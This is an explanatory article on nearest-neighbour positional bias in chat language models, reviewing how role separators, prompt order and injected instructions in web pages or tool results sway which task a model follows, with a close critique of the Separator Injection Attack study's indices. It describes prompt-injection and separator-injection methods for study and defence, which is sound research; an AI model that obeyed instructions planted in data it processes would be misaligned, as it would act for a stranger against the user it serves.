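# Nearest-neighbour positional bias: how an instruction's place in a prompt affects whether a language model follows it

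## How instructions and data reach a language model

Nearest-neighbour positional bias is the tendency of chat-trained language models, when a prompt holds two tasks with a role marker between them, to answer only the task closest to the start of the reply. Li, Wang and colleagues named the effect in *Separator Injection Attack* (2025), a study from Xi'an Jiaotong University. It matters for security as well as convenience, because a stranger may have hidden one of the tasks in a document or web page.

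### One sequence of tokens

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Software first cuts the text into tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, defines tokens as atomic units, such as a word or a piece of a word. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

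Chat works the same way. A user sees separate messages, but the software joins them before the model receives them. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a popular library for running open models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens".

Each model comes with a chat template, which sets how the messages are joined. The template starts each message with a role separator, a token or label that marks the message as coming from the system (the operator's standing instructions), the user, the assistant (the model's own replies) or a tool (a program the model has called, such as a search engine).

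Suppose an operator has set up an assistant with the line "Answer in one sentence." and a user types "Why is the sea salty?" The user sees only the question. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the template used by Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta. Under that template, the model receives one continuous sequence: a marker for the start of the text, a header for the system role, "Answer in one sentence.", an end-of-turn marker, a header for the user role, "Why is the sea salty?", another end-of-turn marker, and a header for the assistant role. The reply starts immediately after that last header. Hugging Face warns that if the software leaves this header out, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, though some models don't need one.

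Templates vary between models. Hugging Face compares two chat models built on the same base model. One template puts an opening and a closing marker around the user's words and gives the assistant no header, while the other puts a header before each speaker. Either model performs far worse with the wrong markers. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which lists the role markers of several model families, also found entirely different token sequences for the same role. These markers are usually special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as reserved vocabulary entries with a structural meaning but no linguistic one. Li and colleagues point out, however, that some models use ordinary readable text as the separator, such as the word "user" in capitals. The results of an experiment on role separators in one model family may therefore not apply to another.

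Inside the network, tokens affect one another through attention. At each layer the network compares a token with itself and with every earlier token, and each comparison yields a score s. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The weights are positive and sum to one, and the token takes in a weighted average of the information at all those places. Raising one weight therefore lowers the others. If four tokens have equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.25. If exp(s) for one of them triples, that token gets 0.5 and the other three drop to about 0.17 each, even though their scores haven't changed. The network computes the first token of the reply at the end of the sequence, so an earlier instruction can affect that token only through attention, either directly or through tokens in between.

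Real models differ from this outline in places. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models with an extra learned term in the denominator of the softmax. This term lets the weights on actual tokens sum to less than one, so an attention unit can ignore every token. Every second layer also limits attention to a band of 128 tokens.

### Training on one request at a time

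A network fresh from its first round of training will continue a question as readily as answer it. Developers turn it into an assistant by instruction tuning, which means further training on example conversations in the model's chat template. Li and colleagues write down what this training optimises. Let Hₜ be the conversation up to and including the user's message in turn t, separators and all, and let aₜ be the reply that the developers want. The training loss, lightly simplified, is

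L = −Σₜ log P(aₜ | Hₜ)

The loss is high when the model gives the desired reply a low probability, and training adjusts the network to lower the loss. The loss is summed over the assistant's words only, so training does not directly reward the model for predicting the user's words or for distinguishing instructions in Hₜ from material to work on. The model learns that distinction only as far as it helps predict good replies. Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, but it too rewards only the reply, which a grader scores as a whole.

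The content of the conversations therefore matters a lot. In a typical sample from Hugging Face's guide to training, the user asks whether the moon or the sun is bigger, and the assistant answers "The sun." Li and colleagues argue that current training largely consists of such exchanges, with one request and one reply. This is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check it for any particular model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, a benchmark of conflicting instructions, note that developers rarely disclose how they train models on input from several sources.

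A multi-task prompt sets two or more separate tasks before the model replies. For example, it might ask whether a text message is spam and which of four answers to a science question is right. A good assistant would do both tasks, so dropping either one is a failure. Multi-task prompts are easy to confuse with two other kinds of prompt. A request for a short recipe in French sets several conditions, but it is one task because a single recipe can meet them all. Other prompts contain instructions that conflict, as when one line demands a reply only in French and another demands a reply only in German. The model can't follow both, so the question is which one it drops.

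### Instructions that arrive inside data

A user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page about beekeeping, where someone has inserted a sentence asking for a poem about bees. The user's request is the trusted instruction because it comes from a person the model is meant to serve. The sentence in the page is an injected instruction because someone else placed it in text that the model was only meant to process. Getting a model to follow an injected instruction is called prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022.

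*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes indirect from direct prompt injection. In indirect injection, the instruction arrives in third-party material such as a web page or a tool result, as in the beekeeping case. In direct injection, the person using the application supplies it. For example, if an operator built a service that only summarises articles, a visitor who pasted the poem request into the article box would be injecting it directly.

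The beekeeping page also produces a multi-task prompt, without the user's knowledge. Li and colleagues argue that prompt injection works largely because models are trained on single requests and then receive two at once. They also consider role separators a key contributing factor.

A human reader would treat the poem request as part of the page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why a language model can't simply do the same by comparing it to a database. A careful programmer sends a database its command and the visitor's text through separate channels, so the database never runs the text as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has only one channel, so the words of the beekeeping page, including the poem request, enter as tokens like any others, and the network uses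 all of them to predict the next token.

Role separators help fill the gap, but they mark only where a message begins and who sent it, not which sentences inside it the model should follow. Messages often mix instructions and data. OpenAI reserves the user role for what people type but also calls it "a catch-all for data". Someone who pastes an article below the words "summarise this" has put an instruction and its data under a single header.

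The separators are also tokens, and the model has to learn from examples how much weight to give them. Wang and colleagues examined how system text differs from user text in a Llama 3 prompt. Only the order of the messages and the delimiter tokens between them always distinguish the two. Other cues, such as the kind of task and the distance from the start of the text, only tend to correlate with the role, but the models the researchers fine-tuned relied on them anyway. A model can therefore treat an instruction's position as a sign of its source, since operators' instructions nearly always come first.

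David C's argument is about the design of these systems and doesn't imply that every injection works. Developers can train a model to be less likely to follow instructions in text after a tool header. But the design can't guarantee that an injection will fail, so researchers measure how often injections succeed.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model follows the injected instruction. If an assistant summarises 200 pages that each contain a planted request for a poem, and writes the poem 50 times, the rate is 25%. A reply with both a summary and a poem counts towards the 50, even though the user got the summary they wanted. A model that refuses every request gets the best possible score, 0%, but is useless, so some researchers measure how often the model follows the legitimate instructions. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026)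 count the replies that satisfy the highest-ranked instructions, and test separately for needless refusals. The attack success rate and the share of replies that follow the legitimate instructions needn't add up to 100%, because a reply can follow both instructions or neither.

### Ranking the sources

A model that can't tell instructions from data by their form might still learn to rank instructions by their source. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which puts the operator's system message at the top, the user's messages below it and tool results at the bottom. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, if an operator sets up a car-sales assistant and the user asks for Spanish, the assistant should switch to Spanish. The model should ignore a lower-ranked instruction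 that doesn't fit, and refuse if it can't proceed without following it. OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user.

Guo and colleagues state the rule formally. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and goes down the ranks. At each rank i, Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy that rank's instructions. If Bᵢ₋₁ and Cᵢ overlap, Bᵢ is their overlap. Otherwise, the rule ignores rank i, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

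Applied literally to the beekeeping page, the formula would have the model write both a summary and a poem. The user's request allows any reply that contains a summary, and some of those replies also contain a poem. The ranking doesn't exclude the poem, because it settles only contradictions and the two requests don't contradict each other. OpenAI's documents add a rule that excludes it. Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction encountered during browsing or tool use as one to ignore, and the *Model Spec* gives tool results and quoted text no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants them some.

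Under the same document, when two instructions of equal rank conflict, the one in the later message supersedes the earlier one. This is sensible, since people change their minds during a conversation. Developers therefore sometimes intend a model to prefer the later instruction. If an experiment puts two contradictory requests in successive user messages and the model follows the second, that result alone does not show a fault. This reasoning does not apply when the model could have done both tasks, or when the later text came from a web page.

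Training of this kind makes a model more likely to follow the higher-priority message, but does not guarantee it. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to prioritize system messages over user messages, then tested them on user messages designed to extract a phrase that the system message had forbidden. The larger model passed 78.0% of these trials and the smaller one 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model from the same year.

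### Place, source and content

When a model ignores its operator, it is hard to tell why from the result alone. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, observe that an instruction's source determines several of its features at once. An operator's policy comes first in the sequence, is sent in the system role and has a label that makes it read like a policy. Any of these could explain why the model follows or ignores it. The instruction's wording matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that the strictness of the phrasing easily sways how models resolve a conflict.

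One trial from the study by Laddha and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. Five sources each specified a different capitalisation style for the field names in a piece of data. In order, they were the operator's policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and, after the line that stated the task, a saved note from an earlier session. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, called the tool a second time and then followed the tool result. The usual ranking of sources would have favoured the operator's policy, and a simple preference for the last instruction in the prompt would have favoured the saved note. The tool result was fourth of the five and came from the least trusted kind of source, though it is debatable whether it was still fourth when the model answered, because the model had called the tool again by then.

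When two instructions compete, researchers can't tell from a single trial how much the position of each one mattered compared with its source and content. To find out, they have to compare trials in which they move an instruction without changing its text, or keep it in place and change the role or label attached to it.

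## What "nearest" means, and how the bias differs from other order effects

The name "nearest neighbor bias" doesn't specify what the instruction is nearest to. It could mean that a model follows the instruction closest to the point where its answer begins (the reply reading), the one closest to the text it is working on, such as a web page (the data reading), or the one in the latest message (the message reading).

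### What the original experiment compared

Li and colleagues gave models pairs of short tasks in two formats. One put both tasks in a single user message, separated by a line break. The other added a user separator between the tasks, so the second task began a new message. In both formats, the second task was closer to the reply.

With the extra separator, the models strongly favoured the second task. The position bias index averaged −0.909, where −1 means a model follows only the last instruction. Without the separator, the index averaged +0.252, a mild lean towards the first task.

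The reply reading can't explain this difference by itself, because the second task was nearest the reply both times but dominated only when it also had its own message. The message reading fits better, because it predicts that the second task will dominate when there is a separator and makes no prediction when there isn't one. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of being in the latest message, because the task in that message was also nearest the reply.

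These two readings can't give opposite answers about which instruction is nearest, because everything in the latest message is closer to the reply than everything before it. They differ only when the latest message contains both instructions. In that case, the later instruction is nearest under the reply reading, but neither is nearer under the message reading.

Li and colleagues' experiment did not test whether models follow the instruction closest to the data. They removed external material to put the two instructions on a more equal footing, so there was no shared document for either task to be closer to. The common claim that models favour the instruction "closest to the data" therefore goes beyond the evidence, though the mistake is easy to make because an injected instruction usually sits inside the data. Laddha and colleagues came closest to testing the claim. They found that Qwen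 3 models follow the later of two conflicting lines less often when both lines come before the statement of the task. The later line is then closer to that statement, so closeness to it doesn't seem to help.

### Four layouts

In the beekeeping example, the trusted instruction asks for a summary of a web page, and the injected instruction asks for a poem. Suppose that an application puts the request, the page and the injection into one user message, in one of three orders. In a fourth layout, typical of an assistant that uses tools, the operator's policy, the user's request and the tool result each have their own message. The readings make these predictions:

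| Layout | Nearest the reply | Nearest the data | In the latest message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, data, injection | Injected | Tie | No prediction |
| Data, injection, instruction | Trusted | Injected | No prediction |
| Injection, data, instruction | Trusted | Tie | No prediction |
| System policy, user request, tool result containing an injection | Injected | Injected | Injected |

The ties arise because both instructions are right next to the data. One could instead count the injection as part of the page, with no distance from the data. Under the data reading, the injection would then be nearest in every row. That reading would mean only that models obey whatever they find in the data, regardless of position.

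The reply and data readings make different predictions only in the second layout, where writing the summary favours the reply reading and writing the poem favours the data reading. To test the message reading, a researcher can send the last part of the prompt as a separate message. Under this reading, the model should then follow the trusted instruction in the second and third layouts and the injected one in the first. Comparing the one-message and two-message versions shows whether the message boundary itself matters.

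The fourth layout matters most for the security of AI agents, but the injection is the nearest instruction there under all three readings. A successful injection through a tool result is therefore poor evidence for any one reading over the others.

### Four explanations for a missing answer

When a reply leaves out something the prompt asked for, the instruction's position is only one possible reason. It also matters whether the model had to leave anything out.

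A model overrides an instruction when it follows an incompatible one instead, and omits an instruction when it drops one it could have followed along with the rest. Li and colleagues used compatible tasks, so the bias they measured is a form of omission. Laddha and colleagues' trial used five mutually incompatible capitalisation styles, so the model had to override at least four.

Two other patterns can look like either of these. A model may tend to do one type of task over another, such as answering the multiple-choice question wherever it appears. Or it may follow the operator's instruction because of who gave it.

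We can tell override from omission by checking whether one reply could satisfy both instructions, as it could with the summary and the poem. Some cases fall in between. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) call it a "soft conflict" when two instructions are hard but not impossible to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words and never repeating a word. They measure it by giving a model just the two instructions, sampling several replies and counting how many break at least one. In prompts with ten instructions, more soft conflict went with lower compliance (a correlation of −0.37), so some apparent omissions probably happen because the instructions are hard to follow together.

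Replies can also fall between the categories. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet one instruction to extract the verbs from a message and a conflicting one to translate the passage into Spanish, it listed the verbs in Spanish. Most errors in their tests came from treating the lower-priority instruction as the main task, but other models sometimes followed both instructions or refused both. A scoring scheme that records only which instruction the model followed would misclassify these replies.

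Swapping the order of the tasks helps distinguish a preference for one type of task from an override or omission caused by position. If the model writes the poem whether the request comes first or last, it prefers the poem. If it does whichever task comes last, position is the better explanation. Li and colleagues' task bias index measures the preference for a task type.

A test can separate deference to a source from an override or omission by keeping the words and their place the same and changing only the role or label. Suppose a model ignores a poem request at the end of a tool result but writes the poem when the same words, in the same place, come from the user. The model was deferring to the user, and it was correct to ignore the request in the tool result. If it ignores both versions, deference doesn't explain the result.

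That leaves task preference and deference. Researchers can tell them apart by having the operator ask for the summary and the user for the poem, then swapping the two requests. A model that prefers poems will write one both times, while a model that defers to the operator will write the summary first and the poem after the swap. Researchers also need to vary which source comes first, because a model that seems to defer to the system message may only be relying on the positional cue that Wang and colleagues found.

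### Reordering compatible instructions

Researchers noticed order effects among compatible instructions before anyone described nearest-neighbour bias. In *The SIFo Benchmark*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran a preliminary experiment with 20 writing tasks, presenting each task's six constraints in all 720 possible orders. Order affected compliance in all three models, but the best place for a constraint varied with the model and the kind of constraint. They then built a benchmark in which each step depends on the one before, which fixes the order.

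Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) studied the question on a larger scale in *Order Matters*. They paired each of 200 tasks with ten different combinations of seven compatible constraints and put each combination in 12 orders, which gave 24,000 prompts. They also ran a version with nine constraints. They tested six models, including Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini.

To describe an order with one number, they introduced the Constraint Difficulty Distribution Index (CDDI). They first rank the constraint types by how often models fail to follow them. Then they compare every pair of constraints in the prompt. If C is the number of pairs with the harder constraint first, D the number with the easier one first, and n the number of constraints, then

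CDDI = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose a prompt asks for a reply in Italian (hard), without commas (medium) and with a postscript (easy). In that order the harder constraint comes first in all three pairs, so the CDDI is 1. Swapping the first two constraints reverses one pair and gives (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Reversing the whole order gives −1.

Models generally did better with the hard constraints first. When Llama 3 8B received all seven constraints in one prompt, it followed 53.3% of them at a CDDI of −1 and 61.0% at a CDDI of 1. The gap for Qwen2.5 7B was about 5 percentage points. The gap was wider when the user gave the task first and then added the constraints one message at a time. Llama 3 8B's final replies satisfied 44.5% of the constraints in the easy-to-hard order and 70.7% in the hard-to-easy order. Even so, it satisfied all seven constraints at most 6% of the time at any CDDI.

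The index describes the whole order, so it can't show whether a particular constraint gains from coming early. The results for each constraint type are more informative. Moving from a CDDI of −1 to 1 brings hard constraints forward and pushes easy ones back. For Llama 3 8B, the effect on some types reversed between the two settings:

| Constraint type | Usual move as CDDI rises | All in one prompt | One message at a time |
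|---|---|---|---|
| Length (hardest) | Earlier | 27.5% → 30.0% | 62.6% → 44.1% |
| Language | Earlier | 28.2% → 67.1% | 64.0% → 70.9% |
| Content, such as a postscript (easiest) | Later | 81.2% → 74.6% | 16.6% → 87.2% |

In a single prompt, all three types of constraint (length, content and language) did better when they came earlier, which is a primacy effect. Across several messages, length and content constraints did much better when they came later, a recency effect, but language constraints did not. Part of the recency effect probably occurs because the model rewrites its answer after each message, and a rewrite can lose a postscript that an earlier version included. This differs from nearest-neighbour bias, in which the model never does the earlier task.

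*SWE-IF* (2025) found a similar split in programming tasks with up to five instructions. Models followed the first instruction best when they received all the instructions at once, and the last one best when they edited the code over several turns. Li and colleagues' results for their two formats and Laddha and colleagues' results for conflicting lines also fit this pattern. These results suggest that being in the latest message matters more than being last.

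The primacy effect within a single prompt is less well established. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found it in most models given lists of constraints, but Mixtral 8x7B and the Gemini and Claude models followed later constraints better. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) compared five positions for a rule in a coding agent's configuration file and detected no effect, though it could have missed a small one.

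*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) responds directly to Zeng and colleagues. It shuffled two to 12 constraints and found that a constraint's position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in whether models followed it. The direction of the effect also changed with the number of constraints. This is stronger evidence against a general primacy effect than against *Order Matters*, whose largest gaps came from extreme orders spread over several messages.

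A small share of variance can also mean a noticeable difference. The strongest correlation in that study, −0.073, came from prompts with five constraints. If it was calculated from individual passes and failures, and about half were passes, the pass rate fell by roughly ten percentage points between first and fifth place. Most of the other correlations were much weaker.

### Omission without reordering

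Models can also fail to follow an instruction that hasn't been moved. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, took 90 prompts from IFEval, a public collection of instructions that a program can check. Each prompt combined a request with a formatting rule, such as avoiding commas. Mittal then appended a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one or more arithmetic problems, or a news article to summarise.

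Without any arithmetic problems to solve, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B followed the rule in 86% to 89% of trials. Adding one problem reduced this to between 78.5% and 83.6%, and adding five reduced it to between 66.7% and 72.2%. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the reply. With one problem, DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 percentage points, although there were only six prompts of each type. Compliance with bans on particular words barely fell.

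The rule always came before the added work, so the experiment shows omission but not an effect of order. Mittal's figures are also evidence against distance as the cause, even though adding work moves the rule further from the reply. Prompts with a news article averaged 892 tokens and those with five arithmetic problems 393, yet the article reduced compliance by 2 to 10 points and the arithmetic by 17 to 20. The samples with five problems were small, so the exact sizes of these reductions are uncertain.

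Mittal also read all 187 replies in which a model did the extra task correctly but broke a rule it had followed without the extra task. In 55 of them, the model followed the rule for the original request but not for the added one. For instance, it avoided commas in a rewritten sentence and then used them in the arithmetic. In another 44, it wrote the required ending partway through and kept writing. One reply finished a rap with "Peace!", as instructed, and then summarised a news story. A person might do the same, since the prompt didn't make clear that the rule for the rap also covered the summary. Some of these failures therefore come from ambiguity about what a rule applies to, and they are less serious than ignoring a whole task.

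### Moving examples instead of instructions

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested ten open models on eight tasks, placing the same block of five worked examples at the start or end of either the system message or the user message. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, average accuracy was about 69% in each of the three places before the question. It fell to 45% when the examples came after the question, compared with 34% with no examples.

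Some of these moves also changed the role of the message containing the examples, but that can't explain the drop. Moving the block from the system message to the start of the user message made almost no difference, but accuracy fell when the block moved from the start of the user message to the end. The paper gives the maximum swing as 20 points in one place and 50 in another, so the averages are a safer guide. There were also exceptions, such as Llama 3 70B, which did better on arithmetic problems with the examples at the end.

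The MMLU result shows that moving material closer to the reply doesn't always make it more useful. It doesn't show that models favour early instructions, because the block contained examples and the question stayed in the user message throughout. Putting the examples last also separated the question from the reply, so either change could have caused the drop.

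## The position bias index and the experiment behind it

Li and colleagues tested each pair of tasks in both orders and calculated two scores from the results, to separate a model's preference for a position in the prompt from its preference for a type of task.

### Two orders, two scores

Suppose a pair of tasks consists of a quiz question and a request to say whether a text message is spam. When the quiz comes first, P₁ is the share of replies that do the task placed first, and P₂ is the share that do the task placed second. Q₁ and Q₂ are the same two shares when the order is swapped, so Q₁ is now the share that do the spam check. P₁ and P₂ needn't add up to one, because a reply can do both tasks or neither.

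The position bias index (PBI) averages the lead of the first-placed task over the two orders:

PBI = ½[(P₁ − P₂) + (Q₁ − Q₂)]

The task bias index (TBI) is half the difference between the two leads:

TBI = ½[(P₁ − P₂) − (Q₁ − Q₂)]

Suppose a model has a pull of strength a towards whatever comes first and a pull of strength b towards the quiz. With the quiz first, both pulls favour the first-placed task, so P₁ − P₂ = a + b. After the swap, the pull towards the quiz favours the second-placed task, so Q₁ − Q₂ = a − b. Half the sum of these two leads is a, the PBI, and half their difference is b, the TBI. Real preferences may not add up this way, and the indices can't show whether they do, because two leads are only enough to solve for a and b.

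Both scores run from −1 to 1. A positive PBI means the model favours the first task in the prompt, and a negative one means it favours the last. A positive TBI means it favours the task that came first in the original order, here the quiz, so the sign depends on the researcher's choice of order.

As printed, the paper's equations give the PBI and TBI each other's values. For the swapped order, Li and colleagues index the rates by instruction, so the first rate belongs to the quiz even though the quiz now comes second. This reverses the sign of the second lead. A model that always did only the first-placed task would therefore get a PBI of 0 and a TBI of 1, instead of a PBI of 1 and a TBI of 0. The formulas work as the paper describes only if the subscripts refer to position, as they do above.

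The mistake is almost certainly in the notation, not the calculation. If the researchers had calculated the scores by instruction, their results would mean that an extra separator makes all four models prefer classification tasks to multiple-choice questions, and that position has hardly any effect. Nothing else in the paper fits that reading.

A reader can work back from published scores to the two leads, since P₁ − P₂ = PBI + TBI and Q₁ − Q₂ = PBI − TBI. This is worth doing for one result in particular. When Vicuna 7B, an open chat model from 2023, received a multiple-choice question and a classification task in a single message, it had a PBI of 0.040 and a TBI of −0.908. The leads are

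P₁ − P₂ = 0.040 − 0.908 = −0.868

Q₁ − Q₂ = 0.040 + 0.908 = +0.948

The classification task led the multiple-choice question by 94.8 percentage points when it came first and by 86.8 points when it came second. Position made little difference, as the PBI of 0.040 indicates, but someone who saw only that figure might conclude that Vicuna treated the two tasks evenly, when it almost always ignored the multiple-choice question.

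### What a score of zero leaves out

The TBI reveals Vicuna's preference, but some differences in behaviour escape both scores. Let B be the share of replies that do both tasks, F the share that do only the first-placed task, S the share that do only the second-placed one, and N the share that do neither. Then P₁ = B + F and P₂ = B + S, so

P₁ − P₂ = F − S

B cancels out and N never enters. Three models that behave in completely different ways can therefore get identical scores:

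| Behaviour in both orders | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | PBI | TBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does both tasks every time | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Does neither task | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Does one task, chosen at random | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A model that does everything it was asked to do scores the same as one that refuses every request.

Reporting all four shares for each order would be better. Four shares that sum to one contain three independent numbers, so the two orders contain six, and the PBI and TBI reduce these to two. Li and colleagues had every reply sorted into "Both", "First", "Second" or "Neither" and charted the shares in an appendix, but their main results give only the indices.

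The missing information matters less when a score is close to −1 or 1. F and S can't add up to more than one, so the average PBI of −0.909 with a separator means that between 90.9% and 95.5% of replies did only the second-placed task. (The paper's introduction gives the nearest instruction an average priority of 95.6%, just above that range, so that figure probably includes some replies that did both tasks.) The average without a separator, +0.252, is much less informative, because anywhere from none to 74.8% of the replies could have done both.

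The separator may therefore have made models drop a task they would otherwise have done, or it may only have changed which task they dropped. For some models, the two leads are enough to tell which happened. When a multiple-choice question and a classification task shared a message, Vicuna can have done both in at most 13.2% of replies in one order and 5.2% in the other, so it was already dropping a task nearly every time. But Llama 2 7B's leads on the same kind of pair were only −0.033 and +0.213, which would fit either a model that usually did both tasks or one that usually picked one more or less at random.

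### The experiment

Li and colleagues tested four open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters each: Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They chose these models mainly for their role separators. Llama 2 and Vicuna put a marker before each message, while Llama 3 and Qwen2 put markers before and after it.

The wider study sampled 200 cases from each of eight public datasets. Four contain classification tasks: spotting spam, judging whether a comment is positive or negative, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other four contain multiple-choice questions. The task pairs used all four classification datasets but only two of the multiple-choice sets, MMLU and OpenBookQA. This gave six pairs of classification tasks and eight pairs that combined a classification task with a multiple-choice question,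 all in both orders. The researchers left out pairs of multiple-choice questions because a reply of just "B" could answer either question.

Each pair went into both templates, with and without the user separator between the tasks. Neither template included an instruction to answer both.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, classified each reply as one of the four outcomes, given both questions and their correct answers. The judging prompt contained contradictory instructions, first to identify which question the reply "correctly answers" and later to ignore correctness. If the judge sometimes treated a wrong answer as no answer, the scores would understate how often models attempted the harder task. This could distort the TBI, but it is very unlikely to have caused the large changes in PBI, because the same questions appeared in both positions and in both templates.

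The results were as follows. "Mixed" means a multiple-choice question paired with a classification task, with the multiple-choice question first in the original order.

| Model | Pair | PBI, no separator | PBI, separator | TBI, no separator | TBI, separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Two classification tasks | 0.042 | −0.579 | −0.103 | −0.114 |
| Llama 2 7B | Mixed | 0.090 | −0.849 | −0.123 | −0.013 |
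| Vicuna 7B | Two classification tasks | 0.301 | −0.995 | −0.151 | 0.005 |
| Vicuna 7B | Mixed | 0.040 | −0.869 | −0.908 | −0.131 |
| Llama 3 8B | Two classification tasks | 0.167 | −0.988 | −0.119 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3 8B | Mixed | 0.929 | −0.999 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2 7B | Two classification tasks | 0.259 | −0.997 | 0.016 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2 7B | Mixed | 0.191 | −0.998 | 0.631 | −0.002 |
| Average | | 0.252 | −0.909 | −0.090 | −0.031 |

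Every PBI was positive without the separator and negative with it. Averaged over the two kinds of pair, the PBI ranged from 0.07 (Llama 2) to 0.55 (Llama 3) without the separator, and from −0.71 (Llama 2) to almost −1 (Llama 3 and Qwen2) with it. On mixed pairs, adding the separator changed Llama 3 from nearly always doing only the first task to nearly always doing only the last.

Vicuna's results on mixed pairs are even stronger evidence, because the separator had to overcome a strong preference for one of the tasks. The classification task led by 94.8 points when it came first and shared a message with the multiple-choice question. With a separator between the tasks in the same order, the multiple-choice question led by 73.8 points, so Vicuna was able to answer the multiple-choice questions it had been ignoring.

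Llama 2 changed least, which may be related to its template. The template puts the user's words between an opening and a closing marker, and the closing marker serves as the assistant separator. An extra user separator in the middle opens a second request before the first has closed. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiment included just one model with this design.

The paper gives no margins of error and doesn't state how many pairs each score is based on. If there were only 200 in each order, the standard error of a PBI could be roughly 0.05. The scores of 0.040 and 0.042 might then be due to chance, so the evidence that models favour the first task when there is no separator is weak for Llama 2 and for Vicuna's mixed pairs. The separator lowered the PBI by at least 0.62 in every row, which is too much to be explained by chance.

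The average TBI without a separator is close to zero (−0.090) because Vicuna's strong preference for classification (−0.908) and Qwen2's strong preference for multiple choice (+0.631) largely offset each other. Qwen2's leads were +0.822 and −0.440, so it favoured the multiple-choice question in either place, but more strongly when that question came first.

Preferences can also cancel within a single row. The rows for two classification tasks pool six pairings, and the order in which the tasks are listed determines the sign of each pairing's score. Suppose a model always picked the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and had no preference among the other three tasks. That task is listed first in two pairings and second in one, so if the pairings count equally, the model would score (1 + 1 − 1)/6, or about 0.17, even though it always picked the same task when it was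 available.

With the separator, the average size of the TBI, ignoring its sign, fell from 0.26 to 0.03. It would be natural to infer that the models stopped caring which task they did. But neither lead can go beyond −1 or 1, and it follows that

|PBI| + |TBI| ≤ 1

As the PBI approaches −1, the TBI must approach zero, whatever the model prefers. On mixed pairs, Vicuna had a PBI of −0.869 and a TBI of −0.131. Their absolute values sum to 1, so Vicuna's preference for classification was as large as it could be given its PBI.

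### Gradient scores

To find out why the separator had this effect, Li and colleagues used a method called attention by gradient, which estimates how sensitive the model's answer is to each word of the prompt. They call this sensitivity "attention", which is misleading because they didn't measure the network's softmax weights.

*PromptRobust* (2023), a study of how models cope with adversarial changes to their prompts, sets out the calculation. It starts with a target answer and the model's loss on that answer. The gradient for a token measures how much the loss would change if the numbers representing that token changed slightly. Adding up the gradients of the tokens in a word gives a vector g for the word, and ‖g‖ is its length. The final score rescales these lengths so that the least influential word in the prompt gets 0 and the most influential gets 1:

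score = (‖g‖ − min) / (max − min)

Li and colleagues averaged these scores over the words of each task:

| Task and template | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task, no separator | 0.024 | 0.137 | 0.099 | 0.078 |
| Second task, no separator | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.068 | 0.080 |
| First task, separator | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.044 | 0.074 |
| Second task, separator | 0.034 | 0.184 | 0.125 | 0.145 |

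When the tasks shared a message, their scores were nearly equal in Vicuna and Qwen2. The second task scored somewhat higher in Llama 2, and the first did in Llama 3, which also had the strongest bias towards the first task. With a separator, the second task scored between 2.0 and 2.8 times as high as the first in every model.

The researchers conclude that attention explains the bias, but the scores don't establish this, mainly because the paper doesn't state which target answer the calculation used. A two-task prompt has at least two possible targets. If the target was the model's own reply, and that reply answered only the second task, then the words of the second task would naturally matter more to it. The scores would then show again that the model had dropped the first task, without explaining why.

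The rescaling causes a smaller problem, because a word's score depends on the most influential word in the same prompt, and adding a separator could change which word that is. The fall in the first task's score in Llama 2, from 0.024 to 0.015, may therefore not mean that the task's words lost influence. Comparing the two tasks within one prompt is safer.

Even that comparison doesn't match the behaviour well. With a separator, Qwen2 had the smallest ratio between the two tasks' scores (2.0) but the strongest positional bias, while Llama 2 had a larger ratio (2.3) and the weakest bias. Four models are too few to establish or rule out a relationship, but one would expect some sign of it if the gradient scores captured the cause of the bias.

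### Training on single requests

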